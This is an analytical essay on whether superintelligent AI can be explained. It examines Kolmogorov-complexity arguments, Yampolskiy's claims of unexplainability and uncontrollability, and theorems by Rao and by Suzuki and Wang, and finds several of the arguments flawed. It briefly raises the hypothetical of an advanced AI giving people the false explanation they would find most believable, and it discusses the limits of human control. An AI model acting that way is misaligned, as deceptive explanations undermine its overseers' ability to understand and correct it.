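# Can a superintelligent system be explained to people? Arguments from the limits of description length

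## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An AI system is explainable to the extent that people can find out, and understand, why it behaves as it does. Public bodies have come to care about explainability, and Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, cite guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Explanation is hard because nobody writes down the behaviour of a modern AI system. Engineers choose the layout of a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and a training procedure then adjusts billions of numbers inside it (the parameters, or weights) until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the weights can read them, but doing so doesn't show why the system answered as it did.

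Some authors think the difficulty is permanent. In their view an accurate explanation of an advanced system would have to be about as complex as the system, and so would not fit into a human head. The extreme case is a superintelligent system, one that outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued the point in prose, and since 2025 several papers have recast parts of it as theorems. The argument has four steps:

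1. A completely faithful explanation of a system fixes the system's behaviour: from the explanation, someone could recompute without error what the system does on any input.
2. Such an explanation is at least as long (give or take a constant) as the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour. The length of that program is the behaviour's Kolmogorov complexity.
3. The Kolmogorov complexity of a superintelligent system's behaviour exceeds what a person can take in.
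4. So no person can fully understand a superintelligent system.

The four steps don't show that nobody could have any *useful* understanding of such a system. That conclusion requires another premise, that an explanation which drops some detail or gets some cases wrong is no good for the purposes people wanted it for.

Step 1 is more or less a definition. Suzuki and Wang first fix a program for interpreting explanations. They then count a text as a completely faithful explanation of a system if the program, given the text and any input, can calculate the probability of each possible output to any desired precision. Identifying the system isn't enough, since a serial number does that and explains nothing. By this definition, the weights of an open model, together with the code that runs them, are a completely faithful explanation, though not one that anybody could read.

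### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. For example, 01 repeated a million times is two million bits long, but the Python command `print("01"*10**6)`, which produces it, is only 17 characters, or 136 bits. A record of a million coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, is half as long as the repetitive string. But unless the tosses happened to fall into a pattern, no program that outputs the record is much shorter than one that contains all of it and prints it. A string is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string can produce it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) introduces Kolmogorov complexity with a similar pair of strings.

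The definition carries over to functions, and so to the behaviour of AI systems. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and K(f) is then the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) for every input x. Step 2 follows almost at once. Let e be a completely faithful explanation of f, with a length of |e| bits, and put the interpreting program in front of it. The two together form a program that computes f, so

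K(f) ≤ |e| + c

where c is the length of the interpreting program plus a little glue, and is the same for every system. (A long explanation can still be easy if it is regular, like the million repetitions of 01. But then, as Suzuki and Wang point out, a short explanation that says the same thing exists too.)

K, the length of the shortest program for a string, depends on the programming language, but only by a constant. Anyone can run a Lisp program in Python by putting a Lisp interpreter written in Python in front of it, and can run Python programs in Lisp the same way. There is therefore a fixed number b such that K in Python and K in Lisp differ by at most b bits for every string. This is the invariance theorem. (Rao writes of a constant factor in his commentary, but the constant in the theorem he proves is additive.) An interpreter of a million bits makes a great difference to a string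 of a thousand bits and hardly any to one of a trillion. The theorem implies that a cleverer notation can shorten an explanation by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of the manual for the notation.

The conditional version, K(y | x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. Suzuki and Wang use it to measure how complex a task is, with x as the input and y as the right output. It can also account for what a reader already knows, since an explanation written for a physicist can be much shorter than one written for a child. It follows from the chain rule in Bédard's notes that, apart from a small logarithmic term, prior knowledge can't shorten an explanation by more than the complexity of that knowledge, because one could always explain the background first to a reader who lacks it.

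Most strings resemble the coin tosses. There are 2^n strings of n bits. Programs are also strings of bits, and the number of programs of at most n − 10 bits is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−10) = 2^(n−9) − 1. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 512 strings of a given length have a program that is at least 10 bits shorter. For 20 bits, the figure is under 1 in half a million. This count doesn't by itself show that any particular network is incompressible, because it applies to strings picked at random, whereas training favours some patterns over others.

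Nobody can settle the question by running a program that calculates K either, because no such program exists. Suppose one did, and it was a million bits long. We could add a loop that goes through all strings in order, calculates K for each, and prints the first one with a complexity above two million. The loop is short, and writing the number two million into it takes about forty bits, so the whole program is little more than a million bits long. Yet it prints a string that no program under two million bits should be able to print, which is a contradiction. Bédard gives the general proof along the same lines.

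People can find an upper bound on K. A compressed file plus its decompressor is a program for the original, so K is no larger than the two together. Lower bounds are much harder to establish. Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory, proved that any fixed system of axioms that proves no falsehoods can establish lower bounds only up to some finite limit. Anyone who asserts step 3 about a particular large system therefore has to justify it by some means other than measuring the system's complexity.

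### Three measures of a model's size

The human side of step 3 is easier to quantify. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading English non-fiction round the clock for a year, at the average speed of 238 words a minute, would get through about 4 billion bits. The record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter and would take fourteen years to read at that rate. Rao gives no figure and writes k for the highest complexity a person can handle.

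These comparisons are between a person and a file, but step 3 is about the system's behaviour, and a large file can produce very simple behaviour. It helps to distinguish the number of parameters, the size of the compressed file, and the Kolmogorov complexity of the function that the network computes.

Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and takes up 811.71 GB at 16 bits per parameter. In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) compressed it to 551.22 GB while keeping its outputs bit-for-bit identical. The saving comes from the 8-bit exponent in each parameter, which sets the parameter's order of magnitude. Only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur, and the exponent holds about 2.6 bits of information on average.

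Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, found much the same in models from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters: a 16-bit weight holds about 11 or 12 bits. They present this as the least that any lossless code could achieve. But they calculate it from how often each value occurs within a layer, and a pattern that ran across many weights would not show up in such a tally. So the compressed file gives an upper bound on complexity, possibly a loose one. (At Suzuki and Wang's reading speed, the compressed Llama would still take about 1,100 years.)

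The complexity of the function can be far smaller than the size of the compressed file. Suppose someone set every weight in the final layer of Llama-3.1-405B to zero. The model would then give every possible next word the same probability, whatever the input. A single line of code could reproduce this behavior, but the model would still have 405 billion parameters, and its compressed file would hardly shrink because nearly all the weights are in other layers.

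DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) studied a less artificial example in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on arithmetic that wraps around. The addition network had to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtract 113 if the sum reached 113. The layer sizes they list imply that this network has roughly 200,000 weights, although the rule fits on one line. At first the network memorised its training examples, a fifth of the 12,769 possible sums. Much later, and quite suddenly, it got the others right as well, provided that the training procedure penalised needless detail in the weights. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

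When DeMoss and colleagues ran bzip2, a standard compression program, on the raw weights, the file size barely changed as the network memorised its examples and then found the rule. Much of a weights file is noise from the random starting values and the randomness of training, and noise doesn't compress. They therefore simplified the weights before compressing them, by rounding them and replacing large matrices with simpler ones, as far as they could without changing the network's error score by more than a set amount. This gave files 30 to 40 times smaller than naive compression, and their size rose as the network memorised and fell as it found the rule. The compressed size is an upper bound on the description length of a near copy of the network, because rounding changes the outputs a little. It is also far from tight, since even their best bounds were too large to yield a non-trivial guarantee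 about performance on new examples.

Noise makes the file larger, and so does redundancy in the weights. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) notes that many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the file without changing any output. A layer of 512 units, the size in those arithmetic networks, can be ordered in so many ways that around 3,900 bits of the file record only the order of the units.

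The link between weights and complexity is tighter when we can choose the network that computes f. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) measures the total size of a network's weights as a sum of powers of their magnitudes. It proves that, for one class of networks, the smallest total that suffices to compute f approaches a fixed multiple of K(f)/log K(f) as K(f) grows. The network an engineer actually has may have a far larger total.

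### Kinds of explanation

How complex a function is also depends on what counts as its output. Suppose the addition network ranks the right answer first on every sum. If its output is just the answer it ranks first, the wrap-around rule is a completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang instead define the output as the exact probability the network gives to each of the 113 answers. Noise in the weights affects the later decimal places of these probabilities, so a completely faithful explanation has to get those right too.

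An approximate explanation agrees with the system on most inputs, or to within a stated error. Rao distinguishes the average error over the inputs the system is likely to receive from the worst error on any input. An explanation that fails on one input in a million has a tiny average error, but if that failure is catastrophic, its worst-case error is as bad as it could be. For a safety-critical system, the worst-case error may be the one that matters.

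An explanation can also be global, covering the behaviour on all inputs, or local, covering one decision or the inputs near it. "Add the two numbers" is a poor global explanation of the addition network, because it leaves out the wrap-around and is right for only 6,441 of the 12,769 pairs. As a local explanation, restricted to pairs in which both numbers are 56 or less, it is always right. Rao proves that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones and still be accurate where they apply. Step 1 of the argument asks for an explanation that is global and exact.

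Interpretability is the study of how a trained network's internal computation produces its behaviour. Researchers record the network's internal values as it runs, look for parts of the computation that correlate with something recognisable, such as the language of a text, and alter those parts to see whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. Other methods explain behaviour without examining the internal computation. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the features of the input. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around a single input. Some researchers train a decision tree to imitate the whole system and accept some loss of accuracy. Suzuki and Wang review many explanation methods and conclude that none aims at complete faithfulness. Their own definition can also cover the internal computation if one counts the network's internal values as part of its output.

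## The argument in prose, from Hayek to Yampolskiy

The argument that some minds are too complex to explain is years older than the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. In 1952 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Sensory Order*, a book on psychology, that the human brain can never fully explain its own workings. He treated explanation as a kind of classification, in which the brain sorts events into classes and combines the classes into a model that it can use to predict what will happen next. Hayek claimed that anything that classifies must be more complex than the things it classifies, so a brain can only explain things simpler than itself.

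Hayek's proof counts the responses needed by an apparatus that classifies objects by n yes-or-no properties. He measures an object's complexity by n and the apparatus's complexity by the number of different responses it needs. That number is 2^n, because the apparatus has to respond differently to each combination of properties. For 20 properties, it is over a million. He also gives the example of a calculating machine that can't display numbers above 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that add up to 999,999,999, nearly as many that add up to 999,999,998, and so on down, so the machine can't display the number of calculations it can do.

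Hayek correctly counted the cases that an apparatus can tell apart, but this count doesn't measure the length of a description, because a short rule can cover any number of cases. The machine can add 500,000,000² pairs of different numbers, and although that figure is too long for the display, it can be written in a dozen characters. Similarly, the Python program `print(input()[::-1])` reads a string and prints it backwards. It responds differently to each of the 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, so by Hayek's count it is vastly more complex than any of them. Yet the program is 20 characters long, while nearly all of those strings have a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits. Hayek's proof therefore sets no limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of what a brain can explain.

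Hayek also distinguished between explaining the principle on which something works and explaining its detail. Knowing how clockwork turns a pair of hands at constant speeds isn't enough to predict where the hands of a particular clock will be at noon. Physicists may know exactly how waves form and travel, but they will probably never predict the shape of a given wave at a given spot on the ocean. Hayek thought the difference was one of degree, and that people can usually get from the principle to the detail by adding complexity to the model. He thought they could never do this for the brain, though they might still learn the principle on which it works.

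He allowed one way around the limit. People who knew the principle might build a machine that reproduced the brain and predicted what it would do, even though they couldn't make the predictions themselves. Modern AI developers are in a similar position with the networks they train.

The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to the modern argument in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He started from Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's theorem that a network of idealised neurons can produce any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. The theorem does not specify how long the description has to be. It is easy to describe how to recognise a triangle with straight sides. But people also recognise triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their outlines, and triangles that consist only of shading, and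 the description grows with every addition. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of what von Neumann called visual analogy, the general ability to see that two shapes are alike. He thought it possible that the simplest definition of visual analogy is the wiring of the visual part of the brain, and that any description in words would be longer.

In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the wiring would then be close to the shortest program for the behaviour. Von Neumann put this forward as a possibility, and said there was no basis for telling whether a verbal definition would take thousands of volumes or millions. The claim doesn't hold for every network, since the addition network described earlier takes far longer to describe than the rule it computes. But seeing, unlike addition, may have no short rule.

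### Yampolskiy's two claims

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. Unexplainability is his claim that nobody can explain certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility is his claim that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. He calls the two results complementary, because one concerns what a system can explain and the other what people can understand. As worded, they are nearly equivalent, at least if "comprehensible" means that some person could completely understand the explanation.

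Both definitions concern local explanations, of single decisions, whereas the four-step argument concerns a global explanation. A single decision that nobody could explain would be enough to satisfy them. Yampolskiy also restricts them to superintelligent systems in new and unrestricted domains. He grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully explainable and comprehensible, and that there is a spectrum of systems between the two extremes.

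His conclusion is much stronger than his definitions. There he writes that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable, and that it loses in one what it gains in the other. Mind Matters' *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2020), a version for general readers, puts this trade-off directly under the title. But the 2019 paper contains a counterexample. A chess program sacrifices its queen and explains the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. That explanation is accurate, and a strong player can follow it. (Yampolskiy jokes in the acknowledgements that his own subject is "accurately explained and completely comprehensible".)

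### The mortgage decision

Yampolskiy's main argument is a dilemma about explaining large networks, which base each decision on billions of weights. An explanation that leaves most of the weights out is inaccurate, and one that includes them all is a copy of the network and doesn't help a person understand it. He gives the example of a network that approves or refuses mortgages on the basis of 100 facts about the applicant. The bank might explain a decision by citing the one or two most important facts. Yampolskiy objects that the other 98 also contributed, and that the decision could have been different if the network had used only the top two.

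A short explanation of a decision can be completely accurate, depending on how much the features it omits could change the result. Suppose the network scores each applicant on 100 features and approves those above a threshold. One applicant's income and payment history put her score 8 points above the threshold, and the other 98 features can lower it by at most 5, so her score stays at least 3 points above. "She was approved because of her income and payment history" is therefore a short and completely accurate reason for the approval. A set of features that guarantees the decision whatever values the others take is called a sufficient reason.

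The sufficient reason leaves out the applicant's exact score, which depended on all 100 features, and why the network gives income the weight it does. If an explanation has to account for those too, Yampolskiy is right that two features aren't enough. But that standard demands 100% accuracy about the whole computation, and an applicant who asks why she got the loan is asking a much narrower question.

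A short sufficient reason may also be hard to find. If the score is a simple weighted sum, the bank can calculate the 5-point figure by adding up the worst case for each of the 98 features. In a network with many layers, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so searching for the worst combination can take an impractical amount of computing.

Some decisions have no short sufficient reason. Suppose the 100 features are answers to yes-or-no questions, and the bank approves everyone who gives an even number of yeses and rejects everyone else. Changing any one answer reverses the decision, so a sufficient reason has to list all 100. The bank's rule is still easy to understand, because it takes one sentence to state and anyone can check a decision by counting the yeses.

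A decision can be impossible to explain briefly only if the rule behind it is long too. Suppose a bank tossed a coin in advance for each of the 2^100 possible sets of answers and recorded the results. If 95 of an applicant's answers are fixed and five are left free, 32 sets of answers are possible, including the applicant's own. The 95 answers are a sufficient reason for the decision only if the other 31 tosses all match the applicant's, which has a chance of 1 in 2^31. There are about 75 million ways to choose the five free answers, so at most 3.5% of applicants have a sufficient reason with 95 answers or fewer. Everyone else needs at least 96 of the 100. A general rule wouldn't help either, because the record of the tosses is almost certainly incompressible.

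No real lender could work like this, because the record would take about 10^30 bits. Any network people can build is far more regular than the coin-toss bank, though it may still be too complex for a person to understand.

### From compression to decisions

Yampolskiy generalises from the mortgage example with an argument about lossless compression. He says an explanation has to be simpler than the complete model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. He represents each decision as an integer that encodes the data and the model that produced it. Some integers are incompressible, by the same counting argument that applies to records of coin tosses. He infers that some decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and simpler than the model.

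But the counting argument doesn't show that a particular decision is incompressible, just as it doesn't show that a particular network is. Similarly, we can't conclude that a given novel is gibberish because most strings of a million letters are.

Explaining a decision also differs from compressing the model that made it. Lossless compression preserves the whole model, including parts that matter only for other applicants. Yampolskiy asks only for the information relevant to one decision, which in the mortgage case was two features and a bound on the rest.

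Yampolskiy considers the reply that a system could restrict itself to decisions it can explain. He answers that the system would then sometimes pass over the best decision, and that doing so could itself be unsafe. This would be a serious problem if the best decisions often had no short explanation. He quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote that simple and interpretable functions don't make the most accurate predictors. Breiman's claim is a generalisation about prediction methods and doesn't measure how much accuracy a system would lose by staying explainable.

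### States, automata and proofs

Another argument comes from Yampolskiy's earlier work on the space of possible minds. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, but there is no upper limit on how many a mind can have, so some possible minds have more states than ours. By the pigeonhole principle, the states of such a mind can't each be matched to a different state of a human mind, and he concludes that people could never fully understand it.

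The principle shows that a person couldn't have a separate mental state for every state of the larger mind, but understanding doesn't require that. A long enough row of light switches has more states than a human mind, and it is still easy to understand. As with Hayek's count, a short rule can cover a large number of cases.

Yampolskiy also suggests that people are to a superintelligent system as a weaker class of automata, which are simple abstract machines, is to a stronger one. For example, a machine with unlimited memory can check whether the brackets in a text match however deeply they are nested, but a finite automaton can't, because its memory is fixed.

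But he also grants that a superintelligent system would have finite memory and speed, and that people would in theory belong to the same class if they had infinite time. The theorems about bracket-matching depend on the difference between fixed and unlimited memory. Without that difference, only a very large practical gap remains, which he illustrates with a short-term memory of seven items for a person and a trillion for a machine. The theorems are also about doing a machine's job, which is different from understanding the machine. No one can keep track of ten thousand nested brackets in their head, but the method for checking them is easy to understand: add one for each opening bracket, subtract one for each closing bracket, and check that the count never falls below zero and finishes at zero.

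Yampolskiy also argues from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which states, roughly, that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list cannot prove some true statements about the natural numbers. He maps an AI system's decisions onto such statements and explanations onto proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He adds that the mapping need not preserve the meaning of the decisions. But if it doesn't, we can't infer anything about a decision from the fact that its corresponding statement has no proof.

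A mapping that preserves the meaning leads to the opposite result. Suppose the network has refused a loan. The statement "this program, given this application, outputs *refuse*" is then true, and the step-by-step record of the computation proves it. Ordinary arithmetic can prove every true statement of this kind. The proof may have billions of steps, far too many for anyone to read, but that problem is unrelated to Gödel's theorem. The theorem could matter for other questions, such as whether a program will avoid some behaviour on all of infinitely many possible inputs.

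*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists dozens of impossibility results and marks whether each has a proof. It marks Gödel's and Chaitin's theorems as proven, and the 2019 paper's unexplainability and incomprehensibility as not proven, commenting that both equate an explanation with a proof. Yampolskiy thus co-wrote a more cautious verdict than the 2019 paper's term "impossibility results" suggests. Brcic's annotated list, *Impossibility theorems in AI*, quotes a warning from the computer scientist Richard Lipton that impossibility proofs are often careless about which methods they cover. When a proof shows that no method of a certain type can solve a problem, Lipton advises looking carefully at methods outside that type. Sufficient reasons are an example, because they neither copy the whole model nor simplify it inaccurately.

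### Intelligence tests and self-knowledge

Yampolskiy also argues from differences in measured intelligence. Universities select students by test scores, and the average quantitative score on the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, is 163 for students heading into mathematics and 148 for those heading into history. He proposes to measure the complexity of an algorithm by the minimum intelligence needed to develop or understand it. Nobody has ever tested above an IQ of 250, so nobody would be able to understand a concept that required more than that.

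But IQ ranks people against one another. Testers usually set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, which puts 250 ten standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^22 would reach it. Such scores are absent because of how testers built the scale and how many people there are, which implies nothing about which concepts people can learn. The GRE averages reflect who chooses to study mathematics, so they don't show that a historian with more time couldn't follow it.

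His comparison with children is more persuasive. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from hears about a seed and an egg, because DNA and fertilisation would mean nothing to them. Yampolskiy expects the gap between a superintelligent system and an adult to be at least as large as the gap between an adult and a child. He adds that an advanced system could exploit this gap by giving people the false explanation they would find most believable. But part of the child's difficulty is missing knowledge, which teaching can supply if the explanation is made longer. Yampolskiy also accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it, so people may understand some systems that they could never have designed.

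He finds further support in the fact that people can't explain themselves. They recognise faces without knowing how. In experiments, patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated made up reasons for what they had done. These experiments show that a system's account of itself can be wrong, which is a good reason not to rely on an AI system's own explanations. But they don't show that no correct explanation exists. The researchers could tell that the reasons were made up because they knew what they had shown to each hemisphere.

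Arthur Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem also concerns self-knowledge. In the words Yampolskiy quotes, it implies that no agent, human or artificial, can meet a "rigorous and deductive interpretation of the self-comprehensibility challenge". Yampolskiy infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself couldn't explain itself. But an agent may be able to explain one decision without fully comprehending itself, and a limit on self-comprehension doesn't limit what others can find out. Hayek made a similar point when he wrote that a more complex brain might explain ours and still be unable to explain itself.

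Yampolskiy cites k-incomprehensibility, a formal measure that Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998 to capture how hard it is to find a good explanation of a string. They remark that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information and not the difficulty of understanding it. A record of coin tosses is incompressible, so its Kolmogorov complexity is high, but once someone says that it came from a coin there is nothing more to understand. A program of a few lines has low Kolmogorov complexity, but it may puzzle mathematicians for decades. Step 3 of the argument, which infers from a behaviour's Kolmogorov complexity that people can't understand it, therefore needs a further argument linking the two. K-incomprehensibility, which Brcic and Yampolskiy list as "just definitions", doesn't establish that link.

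### Control, and the demand for certainty

Yampolskiy extended the argument to control in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He cites a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby about regulators, which are devices that keep a system in a desired state. They proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy argues that people can't control a superintelligent system because they can't model it. But the theorem is about the best possible regulator, and Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves note that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room close enough to the desired temperature without a model of the room's air currents.

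Yampolskiy (2022) states in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that he is analysing the worst case, a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself. He repeats that a fixed program for tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe", and leaves average cases to future work.

Yampolskiy answered objections in an interview with Lucas Perry, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021). By then he was describing simplified explanations as lossy compression, and he agreed that the loss may not matter when the gap in intelligence is small and only the last variable is missing. As the gap grows, he said, the explanation covers less and less of the decision, until it is hardly better than none. He also accepted that written notes, computers and narrow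 AI systems can help people handle more, though he thought large differences would remain.

Perry pointed out that parents give their children lossy explanations all the time, and that good parents still act in their children's interest. Yampolskiy agreed that people could put a superintelligent system in charge on those terms, but said they would then have given up control. This is a fair answer if the aim is control, but it changes the question from whether people can understand the system to whether they can overrule it.

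Perry then asked whether it matters that 100% certainty is out of reach if people can be very nearly certain. Yampolskiy replied that a system making a billion decisions a minute would be bound to fail on its first day, which is unacceptable when one failure could cost all of humanity. The arithmetic supports him, since at that rate even one error in a trillion decisions is more than one error a day. But the calculation is about how often the system makes a catastrophic mistake, and an incomplete explanation can still rule such mistakes out. In the mortgage example, the applicant's approval was certain even though nobody had accounted for her exact score.

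## Theorems about exact explanations

Yampolskiy claimed that an explanation can't be both accurate and simpler than the system it explains. Rao proves a version of this claim, which he calls the complexity gap theorem. He treats the system as a function f and an explanation as a second function g with the same kinds of input and output. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a certain constant, f and g give different outputs for at least one input.

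To prove this, suppose g agreed with f on every input. Then the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) would be no larger than K(g). This contradicts the assumption that g is simpler than f.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, and the proof doesn't even need the constant. It guarantees one input on which the explanation is wrong, without identifying that input or giving any idea how many others there are. Take the bank that approves everyone who gives an even number of yeses to its 100 questions, and suppose it reverses its decision for one particular set of answers. Naming that set takes about 100 bits, unless it happens to be a simple one such as all yeses, so the rule about even numbers is roughly 100 bits simpler than the bank's behaviour. As the theorem requires, the rule is wrong somewhere, but only for one set of answers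 in 10^30. For the bank that tossed a coin for every set of answers, the same rule would be wrong about half the time. The complexity gap theorem is equally true of both banks. (Rao has other theorems about how large the error of a simple explanation has to be.)

### Inputs that never occur

Rao also claims, in a lemma, that every explanation simpler than f has an error above zero, whether error is measured as the worst case over all inputs or the average over the inputs the system receives. He is right about the worst case. Only finitely many functions have programs of at most k bits, so one of them has the smallest worst-case error, and that error is zero only if the function is f.

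For the average error, the lemma fails if some inputs never occur. Suppose the bank's first question is whether the applicant is under 30, and the second is whether she is over 60. Nobody answers yes to both, so the bank never sees a quarter of the 2^100 possible forms. On the forms it does see, its network approves everyone with an even number of yeses and rejects everyone else. On the forms it never sees, the network's outputs match a record of 2^98 coin tosses. Anyone with a program for the network could use it to print that record, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is almost certainly around 2^98 bits, or 3 × 10^29. Yet the rule about even numbers is right on every real application, so its average error is zero.

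Rao's proof covers this case, but one step is faulty. He constructs a simplified function that agrees with f on all the inputs that occur. He asserts that a program for this function, plus corrections for the other inputs, would be a description of f shorter than K(f). But the corrections may be as long as the record of coin tosses, so there is no contradiction. His theorem that the simplest perfect explanation of f has complexity exactly K(f) needs the same restriction. It is true if a perfect explanation has to be right about every possible input, but false if it only has to be right about the inputs that occur.

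Language models accept any string of characters, and nearly all such strings are gibberish that nobody will ever type. Much of a model's Kolmogorov complexity could therefore lie in its responses to gibberish. People can ignore those responses if they only want to know how the model treats ordinary users, but not if they are worried about attackers, who look for strange inputs.

Suzuki and Wang faced a similar problem. They measure a model's performance by its log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The log loss is 3 bits if that probability was 1/8, and zero if the model was certain of the right answer. They wanted to show that a low log loss on a complex task requires a long explanation, so they needed a measure of the task's complexity. An obvious candidate is the Kolmogorov complexity of the true probabilities of the answers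 to each question. They prove that a system with an explanation shorter than this can't reach the lowest possible log loss, but also that such a system can come as close to that minimum as one likes.

Their example starts from a simple formula that gives every possible output a probability. Pick an output that takes a billion bits to describe, raise its probability by a tiny amount, and lower another output's probability to compensate. Anyone who had a program for the altered probabilities could find the special output by comparing them with the formula, so the program must be about a billion bits long. A system that uses the original formula does almost as well as possible, and its explanation fits on one line.

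### From log loss to the length of an explanation

Suzuki and Wang instead use K(y | x), the conditional complexity of the right answer y given the question x. They average it over the questions and answers that come up, so inputs that never occur don't count. Their main theorem relates this quantity to the log loss and to the length of a completely faithful explanation. The explanation can be local, meaning it only has to give the probability of every possible answer to the one question x.

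The proof describes a way to reconstruct the right answer from the question, the explanation and a few extra bits:

1. The interpreting program turns the explanation into the model's probability for each possible answer, as precisely as necessary.
2. A decoder goes through the possible answers in a fixed order and gives each one a stretch of the line from 0 to 1, as wide as its probability.
3. A short code tells the decoder which stretch belongs to the right answer. The wider the stretch, the fewer bits it takes to point to it.
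4. The decoder prints the answer that belongs to that stretch.

Suppose there are four possible answers, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 are enough to tell them apart. These codes are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long, which is exactly the log loss if the answer in question is the right one. Probabilities are rarely so tidy, and the interpreting program supplies them with small rounding errors. Suzuki and Wang show that the code never needs more than 4 bits on top of the log loss. (The method is a standard one from information theory, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding.)

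Put the decoder, the explanation and the code together, and the result is a program that outputs y when given x. It can't be shorter than K(y | x), because that is the length of the shortest such program. If the explanation has n characters of L bits each, it takes up Ln bits. The decoder also has to know where the explanation stops and the code starts, which costs about 2 log₂(Ln + 1) bits. So

log loss + Ln + 2 log₂(Ln + 1) ≥ K(y | x) − c

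where c covers the decoder, the interpreting program and the other fixed parts, and is the same for every system, question and answer. Because the inequality holds for each question and answer, it also holds on average.

For example, suppose an answer has a conditional complexity of 2,000 bits and the log loss is 800 bits. Ignoring the constant, the explanation has to make up the other 1,200 bits. In 7-bit ASCII, 169 characters (about the length of a text message) are just enough, since they take up 1,183 bits and the logarithmic term adds 20.

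The inequality sets a lower limit on the sum of the log loss and the length of the explanation, so what an explanation has to contain depends on how well the system can predict the answer. Suppose the question is how the next thousand tosses of a coin will fall. The answer has a complexity of about a thousand bits, but nobody can predict it, so the log loss is also a thousand bits and the explanation can be empty. If the tosses are already on record and the system has memorised them, its log loss is close to zero, and a completely faithful explanation has to contain the whole record.

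The theorem places no limit on how short an explanation of a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to grant a mortgage, can be. A program that prints "yes" is a few characters long, so K(y | x) is smaller than the constant in the inequality.

The theorem never requires an explanation of one answer to be much longer than the answer, however long the answer is. A program can always contain the answer and print it, so K(y | x) is at most the length of the answer plus a constant. Anyone who can read a 500-word answer can read a 500-word explanation, and the theorem doesn't rule one out. If the system always gives the same answer to a question, there is a trivial explanation that is completely faithful and short enough to read, but useless: "it will output the following text with certainty", followed by the text.

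The constant can also be large. In Suzuki and Wang's proof, it includes three times the length of the interpreting program. A program that interprets explanations in a simple formal language might be small. One that turned English prose into exact probabilities would probably have to contain a language model billions of bits long, and an answer with a complexity of 2,000 bits would then be far too simple for the inequality to be informative.

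Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the whole system can't be shorter, give or take a constant, than the explanation of its response to any one question. This extends their result to global explanations, but it only compares a global explanation with the complexity of a single answer.

### One explanation for many questions

A much stronger bound follows from the same proof, although Suzuki and Wang don't derive it. Take m questions with right answers y₁ to yₘ, and suppose that a single explanation gives the system's probabilities for all of them. We can treat the list of questions as one long question and the list of answers as one long answer. If the system answers each question separately, the probability of the long answer is the product of the individual probabilities, so the log losses add up. The decoder works as before, and we get

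total log loss + Ln + 2 log₂(Ln + 1) ≥ K(y₁, …, yₘ | x₁, …, xₘ) − c

The explanation and the constant appear only once, however many questions there are. The total complexity of the answers can keep growing, and if the system answers well, its log loss grows more slowly, so with enough questions even a very large constant becomes negligible.

Suppose a system can predict the day of the year on which each of a million people was born. If the dates follow no pattern, each takes about 8.5 bits to record, or 8.5 million bits in total. If the system assigns a probability of one half to each correct date, its log loss is 1 bit per person, or a million bits in total. A completely faithful explanation must then supply the remaining 7.5 million bits, which take more than a million characters, or about two novels. A million yes-or-no decisions also produce a substantial bound if a coin toss settled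 each one, because recording them takes a million bits.

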